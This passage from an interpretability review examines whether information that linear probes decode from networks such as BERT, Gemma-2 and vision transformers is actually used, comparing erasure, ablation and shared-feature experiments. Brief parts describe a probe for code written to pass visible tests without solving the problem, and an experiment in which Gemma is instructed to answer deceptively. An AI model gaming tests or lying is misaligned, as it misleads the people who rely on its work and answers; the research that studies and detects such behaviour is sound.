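Erasing a property can also exaggerate how much a network relies on it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, tested erasure on classifiers they had built not to use a particular property. In one experiment, a classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "never". They trained it only on examples that all contained negation words or all lacked them, so negation could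 not help it predict the label. Erasing negation should therefore have left its accuracy unchanged.

Accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the erasure. On two tasks with tweets, where the properties were the author's gender and race, it fell below 60 percent. Amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that the classifiers used these properties.

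The problem lies in the directions that probes choose. Suppose a layer has one unit for contradiction and one for negation, and the data contain four sentence pairs:

| Contradiction unit | Negation unit | Negation words present? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| −1 | −1 | No |
| −1 | 3 | Yes |
| 1 | −3 | No |

The negation unit alone separates the pairs perfectly, with a margin of 1. But a probe that adds the two units, with its weights scaled to length 1, has a margin of about 1.41, so maximizing the margin produces this probe instead. Removing its direction turns the first pair, (1, 1), into (0, 0), which erases the contradiction signal along with the negation signal. Kumar and colleagues prove that this happens under fairly general conditions, even when a probe could reach perfect accuracy without the extra unit.

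Removing random directions can't reveal the error, because they have no particular connection to either property. In a second, more helpful control, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct value of the erased property and retrained its output layer. If the erasure had removed only that property, BERT's accuracy should have recovered. It did for most properties, but it reached only 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so erasing those had removed other information too. Jiang's formal tasks largely avoid this problem, because the erased property is the answer itself.

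Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of failure. They used probes that played no part in the intervention. Completeness is how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. All three scores run from 0 to 1.

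For removing a property with two values, such as singular and plural, the formula for completeness is

completeness = 1 − 2d

where d is the distance between the separate probe's probabilities and an even split. If the probe still gives "plural" a probability of 0.83 after the removal, d is 0.33 and completeness is 0.34.

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, using sentences in which the verb has to agree with the subject despite another noun in between, as in "the boy with the keys". These are three of the results for the last layer:

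| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iterative nullspace projection | Removes number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| AlterRep | Switches singular and plural | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches them using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same linear probes as iterative nullspace projection, but pushes the activations to the other side of each probe's boundary instead of projecting them onto it. Both methods that removed number had low completeness. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is removal itself. Swapping "boy" for "boys" gives a real sentence, but no English sentence has a subject without number, so activations with number removed match no possible input. Probes trained on ordinary activations may then give arbitrary outputs on these activations, which would make the removal look less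 complete than it was.

More reliable methods generally also had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb, partly because some methods remove grammatical number and others switch it. BERT could still be right half the time by chance after number is removed, but it should be wrong nearly every time after number is switched. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and no method was reliable in every layer.

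*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. It reports perfect completeness for its own method, HDMI, and higher reliability than AlterRep and two nonlinear methods on all but one set of sentences. These comparisons judge each intervention by what probes can decode afterwards, so the model may still contain the information.

### What redundancy does to the puzzle's second claim

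Ablating selective units often has little effect on a network, but the network may still use those units. Removing the units that a probe highlights should break the network only if no other part of it can supply the same information. The image classifiers that Hayne and colleagues studied seem to hold that information in more than one place, since separate probes could identify the class from several groups of units with no members in common.

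Redundancy also makes overlap harder to measure. In the 50-unit example, every unit is equally important and ablating any one changes no answers, so a ranking by ablation would be arbitrary. A probe with an L1 penalty might select just a few of the units. The probe's selection and the top-ranked units could then overlap no more than expected by chance, even though the probe and the network use the same signal.

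But to attribute a harmless ablation to redundancy, a researcher has to show that the information is still in the layer afterwards and that removing all of it would harm the network. Donnelly and Roegiest showed only that the information remained in the case of the sentiment neuron. Elazar and colleagues tried to remove all the information about phrase boundaries that linear probes could read from BERT's last layer, and the model predicted words as well as before.

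## Information that can be read but is not used

The fourth possible answer to the puzzle is that a probe can read information the network does not use. BERT's phrase boundaries may be an example. In a network with linear layers, one can calculate exactly which information the later layers do not use.

### What a linear layer ignores

Suppose the next layer computes W·h, where h is the list of activations and W is a table of weights with one row for each unit in the next layer. Any h is the sum of two parts at right angles to each other:

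- h_row lies in the row space of W, which contains every weighted sum of W's rows.
- h_null lies in the null space of W, which contains every list n for which W·n = 0.

The output is therefore

W·h = W·h_row + W·h_null = W·h_row

and h_null has no effect on it. A probe has its own weights, so it can still read information from h_null.

Take a layer with two units, and suppose the next layer adds them together (W has the single row (1, 1)) and outputs "bird" if the sum is above 3:

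| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird, bright light | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Bird, dim light | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Other object, bright light | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other object, dim light | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A probe with weights (1, −1) reads brightness perfectly from the difference between the units. Changing the brightness only moves the activations along (1, −1), which is in the null space. Ablating that direction changes the bright bird's activations from (3, 1) to (2, 2), but their sum is still 4, and the network's answers stay the same on all four images.

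However, setting either unit to zero makes the network miss both birds. The brightness probe puts equal weight on both units, so it highlights exactly the units the network needs, even though the network does not use brightness. This overlap is therefore not enough to show that a network uses the information a probe reads from its units.

Ablating the probe's own direction can also be misleading. In the earlier example, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, and the probe for the signal s has weights (1, −1). If the next layer again adds the two units, its output is s + 2n, which depends on s. Ablating the probe's direction leaves this output unchanged because the direction is in the layer's null space. To find out whether a network uses a property, we need to know how the activations change when the property changes. Here they change along (1, 0), the pattern that Haufe and colleagues' method would give.

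The null space can be large near the output. If a final layer turns 768 activations into 10 class scores, its row space has at most 10 dimensions, so at least 758 dimensions cannot affect the scores. Earlier in a network, several components usually read the same activations, and many networks carry activations forward past each layer, so few directions there have exactly zero effect. A direction may also matter for some inputs but not others. To measure how much such a network uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations along it and run the later layers.

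### The same function with different representations

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed how closely a network's representation (its internal activity) is tied to the function it computes, using mathematics for two-layer linear networks and simulations for nonlinear ones. They found that two networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with similar representations.

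The algebra of a linear network shows how this can happen. If the first layer computes h = W₁x from the input x, and the second computes W₂h, the output is W₂W₁x. Let G be any invertible matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix, G⁻¹, can undo. Replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ gives

(W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)x = W₂W₁x

Two networks can give the same output as each other on every input, even if their intermediate activations are very different. Networks can also share a first layer but compute different functions from it, as the three networks that read x₁ and x₂ differently did.

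A network can perform well on new inputs without discarding information it does not need. Braun and colleagues show that neither low error on new inputs nor robustness to noise in the input forces a network's representations to fit the task. Networks that are robust to noise in their weights, however, have to use task-specific representations.

The two-unit layer suggests a reason. If random noise with variance σ² disturbs each weight of the next layer independently, the output noise has variance

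σ²(h₁² + h₂²)

For the bright bird, this variance is 10σ². Without the brightness signal, the activations are (2, 2) and the variance falls to 8σ². Information in the null space does not affect the output when the weights are exact, but it makes the output less reliable when they are inexact.

This gives some reason to expect that networks robust to weight noise will contain less unused information. The mathematical results apply to two-layer linear networks, so the amount of unused information in large nonlinear networks still has to be measured.

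### Why an unused signal can predict behaviour

A car's speedometer shows the car's speed but has no effect on it. Someone who reads it can predict how far the car will travel in the next minute, but removing it does not slow the car, and pushing the needle up does not make the car go faster. The prediction works because the turning wheels both move the car and drive the speedometer. If the wheels spin on ice while the car stays still, the reading no longer predicts the motion.

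A network can contain information that a probe can read but later layers don't use. Suppose an early layer estimates whether an image contains a bird, and later layers use that estimate to give the answer. If the estimate also changes the activations along a direction that later layers ignore, a probe on that direction can predict the network's answers, even though ablating the direction doesn't change them.

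How well a by-product predicts the network's answers depends on where the common cause is. Imagine a network that is right on 80 percent of images in a task with two possible answers, and compare two by-products:

- The separate by-product comes from a different computation on the image. It gives the true class 90 percent of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the network's.
- The copied by-product comes from the same estimate as the network's answer, but random noise reverses it 10 percent of the time.

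| By-product | Matches the true class | Matches the network's answer | Matches when the network is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate | 90% | 74% | 10% |
| Copied | 74% | 90% | 90% |

The copied by-product predicts the network's answers better than the separate one does, although it is less accurate about the image. So if a probe repeats the network's mistakes, that is good evidence that its signal shares a cause with the network's answer. It is weaker evidence that the network uses the signal, because the copied by-product repeats 90 percent of the mistakes without affecting any of them.

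A probe could help explain a network even when it highlights nothing the network needs. For example, it could read an unused copy of the estimate behind the network's answer. The copy reveals that estimate, just as a speedometer reveals how fast a car's wheels are turning. But it does not show which parts of the network turn the estimate into an answer, and predictions based on the copy can fail when its correlation with the estimate changes.

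### Counting objects in a vision transformer

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, looked for readable but unused information in a 12-layer vision transformer that counts objects. The model represents each image patch as a list of numbers, called a token, and uses an extra token, CLS, to collect information from the whole image for the final answer.

They trained the network on images containing one to ten black shapes, either squares that filled one patch or rectangles that filled three. The network reached 100 percent accuracy on both training and test images. They then fitted linear probes to predict the total count from a single token, and used activation patching to find which tokens affected the answer.

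One patching test used an image of a square and a rectangle, and a second version without the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's tokens from the first image into the second changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in the early layers. This would be expected if those tokens represented the presence of an object at that location.

They also copied the square's token from the first image into the second. The square was in both images, so the copy did not add an object. But in the middle layers, it changed the answer from 1 to 2. Copying in the other direction changed the answer from 2 to 1. The square's token must therefore have contained some information about the rest of the image.

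The probe and patching results disagreed in both the middle and the final layers:

| Layers | Token | Can a probe read the total count? | Does copying the token change the answer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle | Object | Only weakly | Yes |
| Middle | CLS | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| Final | Object | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| Final | CLS | Over 90% accuracy | Yes |

Huang and Chang suggest that the CLS token is still receiving information from the object tokens in the middle layers, but that this transfer has finished by the final layers, so the count in the object tokens no longer matters. They call this account preliminary. It would also explain why copying the CLS token too early has no effect, since the object tokens could still supply the original count and override the copied one.

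The network's design explains part of the result for the late object tokens. If the final answer comes only from the CLS token, nothing left in the object tokens after the last layer can affect it. The object tokens lose their influence several layers earlier, though, which is more informative. Even there, replacing one object's token leaves the original count in all the other tokens, so these other copies could partly explain the loss of influence. Replacing all the object and background tokens together would be a stronger test.

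The weak probe results in the middle layers also call for caution, because the whole task had only 750 training images and each token has 768 numbers. A probe could therefore miss information that more data would reveal. The patching results still suggest that the count in these tokens is imprecise. When Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's tokens from an image with three objects into an image containing only the rectangle, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3. They tested 20 pairs of images and found the same general pattern.

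These results are a problem for anyone who uses probe accuracy to locate a computation. Accuracy would be higher at the object tokens in the final layers, which no longer affect the answer, than at the middle-layer tokens that do affect it.

### When a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong

When a probe is more accurate than the model it reads, the difference can look like proof that the model has information it does not use. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, found a large difference in eight language models on 80 questions about cause and effect. The story in each question contradicts common sense, for example by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer.

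Linear probes were fitted to the models' activations on questions that agreed with common sense, then tested on the 80 that did not. In every model, the probes identified the answer that the story supported at least 96.9 percent of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35 to 52.5 percent of the time. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels did much worse, so memorisation does not explain the gap.

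Even so, the information did affect the model's output in one test. Ding and Zhang gave the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 pairs of prompts that differed only in having the cause and effect swapped. The swap normally changes the model's probabilities for the next word. Removing a direction for the answer from layer 27 reduced this change by 96.3 percent, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But they ran this test on 30 pairs of commonsense questions, so it does not show how much the direction affects the questions that produced the gap.

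Shifting the model's activations along that direction did not reliably change its yes-or-no answers. Copying in the entire layer-27 activation at the last word from a matching commonsense question corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers (57.1 percent). This is only slightly above the 50 percent expected if the copying had made the model choose between "yes" and "no" at random, although two control patches did much worse. The model has 28 layers, so copying an activation this late also comes close to copying the other question's answer.

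The form of the question made a larger difference. When the model had to choose between two options, one for each causal direction, it was right 98.8 percent of the time. A model can therefore use information for one kind of answer but not for another, so we have to specify the behaviour when we say that a model does not use some information.

The probes may also have read more than the causal direction. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label in their main test was partly confounded with the question format. Probes fitted to one form of wording and tested on another averaged only 67.2 percent accuracy. Some of the gap may therefore come from cues in the wording that helped the probe but did not amount to an understanding of the story.

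### Comparing layers in Chameleon-7B

Probe accuracy can also be high throughout a network while ablation has a large effect in only a few layers. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text.

The model processed two kinds of written problem. One asks whether a series of movements leads back to the starting point, and the other asks whether a logical expression is true. A linear probe on all 4,096 units identified the kind of problem with perfect accuracy at all 32 layers, partly because the two kinds use different words.

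Zhang and colleagues then ablated the direction between the model's average representation of text and its average representation of images. At layer 5, this lowered accuracy on the movement problems by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on the logic problems by 5.6 points. Ablating the direction at layer 20, in a separate run, changed accuracy on the movement problems by only 0.8 points. The full probe was equally accurate at both layers, so its accuracy did not reflect this difference.

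The full probe, however, could use any of the 4,096 dimensions, while the ablation removed only one, so they did not test the same information. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted a second probe that could read only the ablated direction. Its accuracy was 100 percent at layer 5 and averaged 94 percent in layers 0 to 6, 98 percent in layers 7 to 15 and 68 percent in the remaining layers. Its accuracy correctly suggested that the direction would matter less at layer 20, but did not single out layer 5. Random directions also separated the two kinds of problem well, so even the 100 percent result is weak evidence that this direction was special.

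The narrower probe helped less in two other models. In BAGEL, which has separate routes for understanding and generating images, a probe using the text-image direction for the understanding route reached 72.9 percent accuracy at layer 27, well above random directions. Yet removing part of the activity along this direction did not harm spatial tasks more than other tasks. Because the removal was only partial, the model may use the activity that remained.

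The opposite happened in Qwen3-VL-8B. At layer 8, a probe on the text-image direction distinguished movement problems from logic problems with only 54.0 percent accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5 percent for random directions. But ablating the direction lowered accuracy by 75.7 points on a task about coloured objects and raised it by 2 points on a logic task. The ablation hardly affected the movement problems in this model, so there was little reason to expect the direction to identify them.

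In these experiments the probes mostly predicted which task the model was doing, while the ablations tested whether it could do the task. Zhang and colleagues also probed for the content of the movement problems. In the model Emu3, a probe predicted whether the final position was ahead of or behind the starting point with 90.4 percent accuracy, against 67 percent for always choosing the more common answer. Emu3 itself solved only 12 to 18 percent of the same problems.

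They conclude that Emu3 represents the position but fails to use it. This conclusion is uncertain for two reasons. The problems have yes-or-no answers, so a score this far below 50 percent suggests that the model often failed to give a valid answer. The probe was also most accurate at the first layer, so it more likely relied on the wording of the instructions than on a position the model had worked out.

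### Neurons that predict a choice

Neuroscientists face the same problem when a brain area's activity predicts what an animal will do, but silencing the area has no effect on its behavior. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues studied an example in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* (2018), in which monkeys had to judge whether they were moving left or right of straight ahead.

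Researchers compared two areas of the monkey brain, VIP and MSTd. Neurons in VIP predicted the monkeys' choices substantially better than neurons in MSTd did. But silencing VIP with a drug did not significantly impair the monkeys' judgements, while silencing MSTd did. The original recordings and the VIP silencing came from different monkeys, so the researchers repeated the test in another monkey, at VIP sites where they had already found strongly predictive neurons. The results were similar.

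Choice correlation measures how closely a neuron's activity follows the animal's choices when the stimulus stays the same. If the brain adds up the activity of many neurons using weights w, the choice correlation of neuron k is

C_k = (Σw)_k / (σ_k √(wᵀΣw))

Here Σ is a table of how the neurons' random fluctuations vary together, σ_k is the size of neuron k's fluctuations, and wᵀΣw is the variance of the weighted sum. Suppose two neurons' fluctuations each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, and the brain uses only the first neuron, so w = (1, 0). The choice correlations are then 1 and 0.8. The second neuron predicts the choice well but does not influence it, like a by-product in an artificial network.

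Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues found two explanations that could fit the data. In the first, the brain gives VIP very little weight in this task, so silencing it has little effect, and VIP predicts choices mainly because its activity fluctuates with MSTd's.

In the second explanation, the brain gives VIP too much weight. With the values they estimated for this case, a judgement based on MSTd alone has an error variance of 15, and one based on VIP alone has a variance of 45. The fluctuations of the two areas are unrelated, and the brain gives MSTd 0.8 times as much weight as VIP, or about 44 percent of the total. The variance of the combined judgement is

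0.44² × 15 + 0.56² × 45 ≈ 17

Silencing VIP leaves a variance of 15, so performance barely changes, while silencing MSTd raises it to 45. The best weighting would give MSTd three-quarters of the weight and reduce the variance to about 11. The brain uses VIP heavily in this case, but removing it does no harm because the noise it adds offsets the benefit of its information.

This calculation assumes that when one area is silenced, the other takes over its share of the weight. An artificial network does not adjust its weights after an ablation, so the numbers do not carry over directly. But the example shows why an ablation that barely affects accuracy does not always mean that the removed information was unused or had a spare copy. Silencing VIP could change many individual choices without changing how often the monkey is right. In an artificial network, researchers can check for this by counting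 changed answers as well as measuring accuracy.

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues consider the first explanation much more likely, because the second would require the brain to waste more than 99 percent of the information available in a population of 1,000 neurons. They propose testing the two by partially silencing VIP, which should improve the monkeys' judgements if the brain gives VIP too much weight, but make almost no difference if it gives VIP little weight.

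A unit's activity can also be a poor guide to its influence because later parts of the network transform that activity. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024) reports this from toy examples and artificial networks in which its method disturbed units at multiple sites. A large activation can have little effect if the unit's outgoing weight is small.

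### Information that is both carried and used

In 2017, Panzeri and colleagues used the term "intersection information" for information that neurons carry about a stimulus and that the animal also uses to make its choice. For a probe, the corresponding quantity is the decodable information that affects the network's answer. Measuring this is better than measuring the overlap between the units the probe relies on and those the network relies on. In the two-unit layer, the brightness probe and the network relied on the same units, but the intersection information about brightness was zero.

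One way to look for intersection information is to check whether the network is right more often when the signal is right. If it uses the signal, errors in the signal should tend to cause errors in its answers. The two by-products from the earlier example give very different results:

| By-product | Network accuracy when the by-product is right | Network accuracy when the by-product is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
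| Separate | 80% | 80% |
| Copied | 97% | 31% |

The check correctly shows no sign that the network uses the separate by-product. But it makes the copied by-product look important, although the network doesn't use it either. The two kinds of error occur together because both come from the same earlier estimate. To tell a used signal from a copied by-product, researchers have to change the signal while holding the earlier estimate fixed and see whether the network's answer changes.

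## Do the probe and the model rely on the same features?

Hayne and colleagues judged overlap by comparing heat maps of image classifiers. Two preprints from 2026 measure it more directly in language models. Each lists the features that matter to a probe and those that matter to the model's output, then removes features that are on both lists or on only one. Both preprints compare features instead of units, so we first need to define a feature.

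### Splitting a layer's activity into features

A common explanation for why one unit can take part in representing several concepts, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) outlines, is that a layer represents more properties than it has units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover a separate direction for each property. It approximates a layer's activations h as a sum:

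h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, which researchers call a feature. The number fᵢ is how active that feature is on the current input, and b is a constant. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes the network's two parts, an encoder that computes the fᵢ from h and a decoder that adds up the directions. Training keeps most of the fᵢ at zero for any given input.

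For example, suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) equal 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) and also 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder favours the second description because it uses only one active feature.

To ablate a feature, researchers subtract fᵢdᵢ from the activations. If the feature is inactive, this changes nothing.

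A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it imitates a step of the network's computation. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders to predict an MLP block's output from its input. An MLP block is one of the main processing steps in each transformer layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can help predict the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers.

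An autoencoder's features never reproduce the activations exactly, and the part they miss can contain most of a probe's signal. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues tried their method on a probe that detects code written to pass visible tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder's features accounted for only 26 percent of the probe's score. Removing 50 features changed 32.7 percent of the probe's predictions on the autoencoder's approximation of the activations, but only 2.1 percent on the real activations. Comparing the probe's features with the model's would have shown little in this case, because the features missed most of what the probe read.

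### Counting shared features for a truth probe

In their main experiment, Tiwari and colleagues gave the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements about cities, inventors, chemical symbols and similar topics, and told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". They used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features for layer 20, from the collection that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released in *Gemma Scope* (2024).

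Their probe was a direction for truth, which they found by measuring how activations change when a statement is true instead of false. A random true statement scored higher on it than a random false one 98 percent of the time. This direction is closer to what Haufe and colleagues call a pattern than to ordinary probe weights, so its large entries are unlikely to belong to units that only cancel noise.

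They ranked the features in two ways:

- **For the probe**, by |w·dᵢ|, where w is the probe's direction. This is how much the probe's score changes when the feature's activation rises by 1.
- **For the model**, by the gradient of M, the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". This is how much M changes, per unit of activation, when the feature's activation changes very slightly. They took its absolute value and averaged it over the statements.

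The two lists had few features in common:

| Features taken from each list | Shared features | Percentage shared | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 2 | 12.5% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 12 | 12.0% | 0.61 |
| 200 | 22 | 11.0% | 2.44 |
| 1,024 | 126 | 12.3% | 64 |

The two lists share only 12 of their top 100 features, though that is about 20 times as many as expected by chance. With longer lists, the percentage shared barely changes while the percentage expected by chance rises, so the overlap in the top 1,024 is only about twice the number expected by chance. Across all the features, the rank correlation is 0.10.

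The penalty on large weights affects a probe's list of top features as well as its ranking of units. Tiwari and colleagues also fitted logistic regression probes, which all classified the training statements with at least 98 percent accuracy. A weakly penalised probe shared about 23 of its top 30 features with an unpenalised one, but a strongly penalised probe shared only about 4. Because of this difference, the researchers left these probes out of the main comparison. A mismatch between a probe and a model is less informative if the probe's list depends on how the researcher fitted it.

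Some mismatch may also arise because features play different roles. Arad and colleagues studied randomly chosen features in two Gemma-2 models and found that most either tracked words in the input or promoted words in the output, and few did both. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary", but strengthening it did not steer the output towards that word. A feature in layer 22 made the model write about hair, although it did not respond to the word "hair" in the input.

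Features that tracked the input were most common in the first half of the layers, and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B is just inside that half. A truth probe at that layer may therefore highlight many features that describe the statement but have little direct influence on the next word. This is only a possible explanation, because Arad and colleagues did not choose their features with a probe, and later layers can use a feature that does not promote any particular word.

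### Removing the features

Tiwari and colleagues next removed three equal-sized groups of features. The shared features ranked high for both the probe and the model. The probe-only features ranked highest for the probe but were not among the model's top features. The third group was a random sample of the remaining features.

Removing 16 shared features flipped 13 percent of the model's "True" or "False" answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing the same number of probe-only features flipped about 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The model still answered either "True" or "False" every time, so garbled output did not cause the changes.

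The probe's score followed the opposite pattern. Removing probe-only features changed it by 24 percent, while removing shared features changed it by only 5 percent.

Tiwari and colleagues also found the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The shared features again changed more of the answers than the probe-only features did, 12.2 percent compared with 8.5 percent, but the gap was smaller.

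The random group is a weak control. Most features are inactive on any given statement, so removing 16 random ones usually subtracts almost nothing. Random features with the same average activity as the shared ones would have been a fairer comparison.

It is also unclear whether the shared features represent truth. In one run with 800 statements, the removal changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". This is partly because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but the removal also changed a larger share of the "True" answers (12 percent) than of the "False" ones (4 percent). Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the removal took away evidence for "True". But some of these features may instead make the model more likely to say "True" whatever the statement. The gradient ranking would favour such features too, because M compares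 the scores of the two words.

### Taking a feature's activity into account

Both rankings measure what would happen if a feature's activation changed, but not how active the feature actually is. They can therefore disagree even when the probe and the model depend mostly on the same feature. Consider three made-up features:

| Feature | Effect on probe per unit of activation | Effect on output per unit of activation | Average activation | Total effect on probe | Total effect on output |
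| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The top feature by effect per unit is A for the probe and C for the output, but the top feature by total effect is B for both.

To take activity into account, Tiwari and colleagues gave each feature a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights to reproduce the probe's score from as few features as possible. They then removed the 16 features with the largest weights and compared the result with removing other groups of 16:

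| Features removed | Answers changed | Change in probe's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected using activity | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| Shared | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The probe's score was expected to change a lot because the features were selected for that effect. The change in the model's answers was unexpected because the selection used no information about its output. These 16 features changed nearly as many answers as removing the whole truth direction, which changed 18.1 percent. Only 3 of them were among the 16 features closest to the probe's direction.

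This is better evidence of overlap than the 12 shared features in the top 100. It suggests that the features contributing most to the probe's score on real statements also matter to the model's answers. If both rankings took feature activity into account, the overlap might be much higher than 12 percent.

However, setting very active features to zero can exaggerate the damage, as it can with units, so it would help to repeat the test by setting each feature to its average activation instead. But the amount of activity removed cannot explain all the differences between groups. Removing the 16 features closest to the probe's direction changed fewer answers than removing the shared features, even though those 16 accounted for 13.9 percent of the activations' length and the shared features accounted for 5.7 percent.

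Closeness to a probe's direction may be more useful for steering, in which researchers strengthen a feature to change what a model writes. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features close to a probe's direction tend to be similarly effective for steering. The two results are compatible because steering can activate a normally inactive feature, whereas ablation can only remove activity already there.

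### How much of the difference comes from the selection

The way Tiwari and colleagues selected features creates some of the difference in changed answers between the shared and probe-only groups. They counted a feature as shared only if it ranked high for its effect on the output, and they excluded such features from the probe-only group. Testing on new statements does not remove this bias, because a feature that affects the output on one set of statements will usually affect it on another.

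Removing the features with the highest gradients changed only 5.4 percent of answers, while removing the shared features changed more than twice as many. The bias cannot fully explain this difference, because if a strong effect on the output were enough, removing the highest-gradient features should have changed the most answers. It seems to matter that the shared features also rank high for the probe.

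The reason is less clear. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that shared features are both active and close to the probe's direction. But neither ranking measures activity, and the gradient ranking's correlation with activity was only 0.07.

Removing features may also have little effect because their contributions cancel out. The gradient ranking uses absolute values, so it can combine features that push towards "True" with features that push towards "False". The shared features mostly pushed the same way, but removing lower-ranked ones as well did eventually produce cancellation. The share of changed answers rose to 31% with 96 features removed, then fell to 10% with all 126 removed.

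A cleaner test would compare two groups matched on gradients, activity and the balance between the two answers, but with different |w·dᵢ|. If the group closer to the probe's direction still changed more answers, the probe would provide information about the model that the gradients do not.

### Tracing a toxicity probe back through the model

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) compared a probe and a model by tracing how each produces its result. They studied Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model with 26 layers. Their toxicity probe was the difference between the model's average activations on toxic sentences and on harmless rewordings of them. They ran the main test at layer 22, where a version of the probe that corrected for how the activations vary was 90 percent accurate.

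For each prompt, Palit and colleagues built two attribution graphs, using the method from *Circuit Tracing*. The method replaces the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder and starts from one chosen number. It finds the features that contributed to that number, then the features that contributed to those, and so on back to the input. One graph started from the probe's score, and the other from the model's score for the next token (a word or part of a word). They kept the features that together accounted for 80 percent of the effect on the chosen number.

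They then removed the features that appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the output's graph, or in both. They did the same for three other properties, including whether a statement is true:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next tokens changed | Truth score | Next tokens changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Probe-only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
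| Output-only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Shared | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, the probe-only features strongly affect the probe but not the next token, and the output-only features do the reverse. The separation is weaker for truth. Removing probe-only features lowered the truth score by only 29 percent and changed a quarter of the tokens, while removing shared features lowered the score by 93 percent and changed two-thirds. Palit and colleagues suggest that checking facts uses some of the same processing as producing text. This is plausible because a model needs the information that Tokyo is the capital of Japan both to classify that statement as true and to complete a sentence stating it.

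The way the features were selected determines even more of the result here than in the Gemma-2-9B experiment. Palit and colleagues chose output-only features because they contributed to the predicted token, and there were about 350 of them for each toxicity prompt. It would be surprising if removing them all left the token unchanged. These features also barely affect the probe's score, because any that contributed much to it would have been in the probe's graph. The same reasoning applies to the probe-only features' effect on the output.

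The size of the probe-only effect is more informative. For toxicity, removing the roughly 190 probe-only features lowered the score by 60 percent. If the probe and the next token depended on the same features, this group would contain few features, and removing them would hardly change the score.

Palit and colleagues did not report results for random features, so it is hard to tell how many tokens would change after removing any large group of features. For toxicity, the probe-only features provide a partial control. Removing 190 of them changed no tokens, so the 38 percent changed by removing the 166 shared features is not just a result of removing many features. Another weakness is the number of prompts, which Palit and colleagues say was 50 per property. Even if no tokens changed in 50 prompts, the true rate could be as high as about 6 percent. The number also cannot have been exactly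 50 for every property, because 50 prompts could not produce the 25 and 67 percent reported for truth.

The results for a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, were less consistent. Removing output-only features again changed every token and barely affected the probes. But removing the shared toxicity features raised the probe's score from 0.43 to 0.67 instead of lowering it. The truth probe was only 55 percent accurate, so its result is weak evidence of how a working probe relates to the model.

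### Why the studies disagree about shared features

The two studies reach different conclusions about how many features are shared and how much those features affect the probe.

Tiwari and colleagues found that about 12 percent of the probe's top features were also among the model's top features. Palit and colleagues describe the features behind the probe and the output as largely separate, but they seem to overlap much more than that, judging by the paper's own counts. For toxicity, the probe's graph had about 190 features that were not in the output's graph and 166 that were, so almost half were shared. For the other three properties, between 46 and 60 percent were shared.

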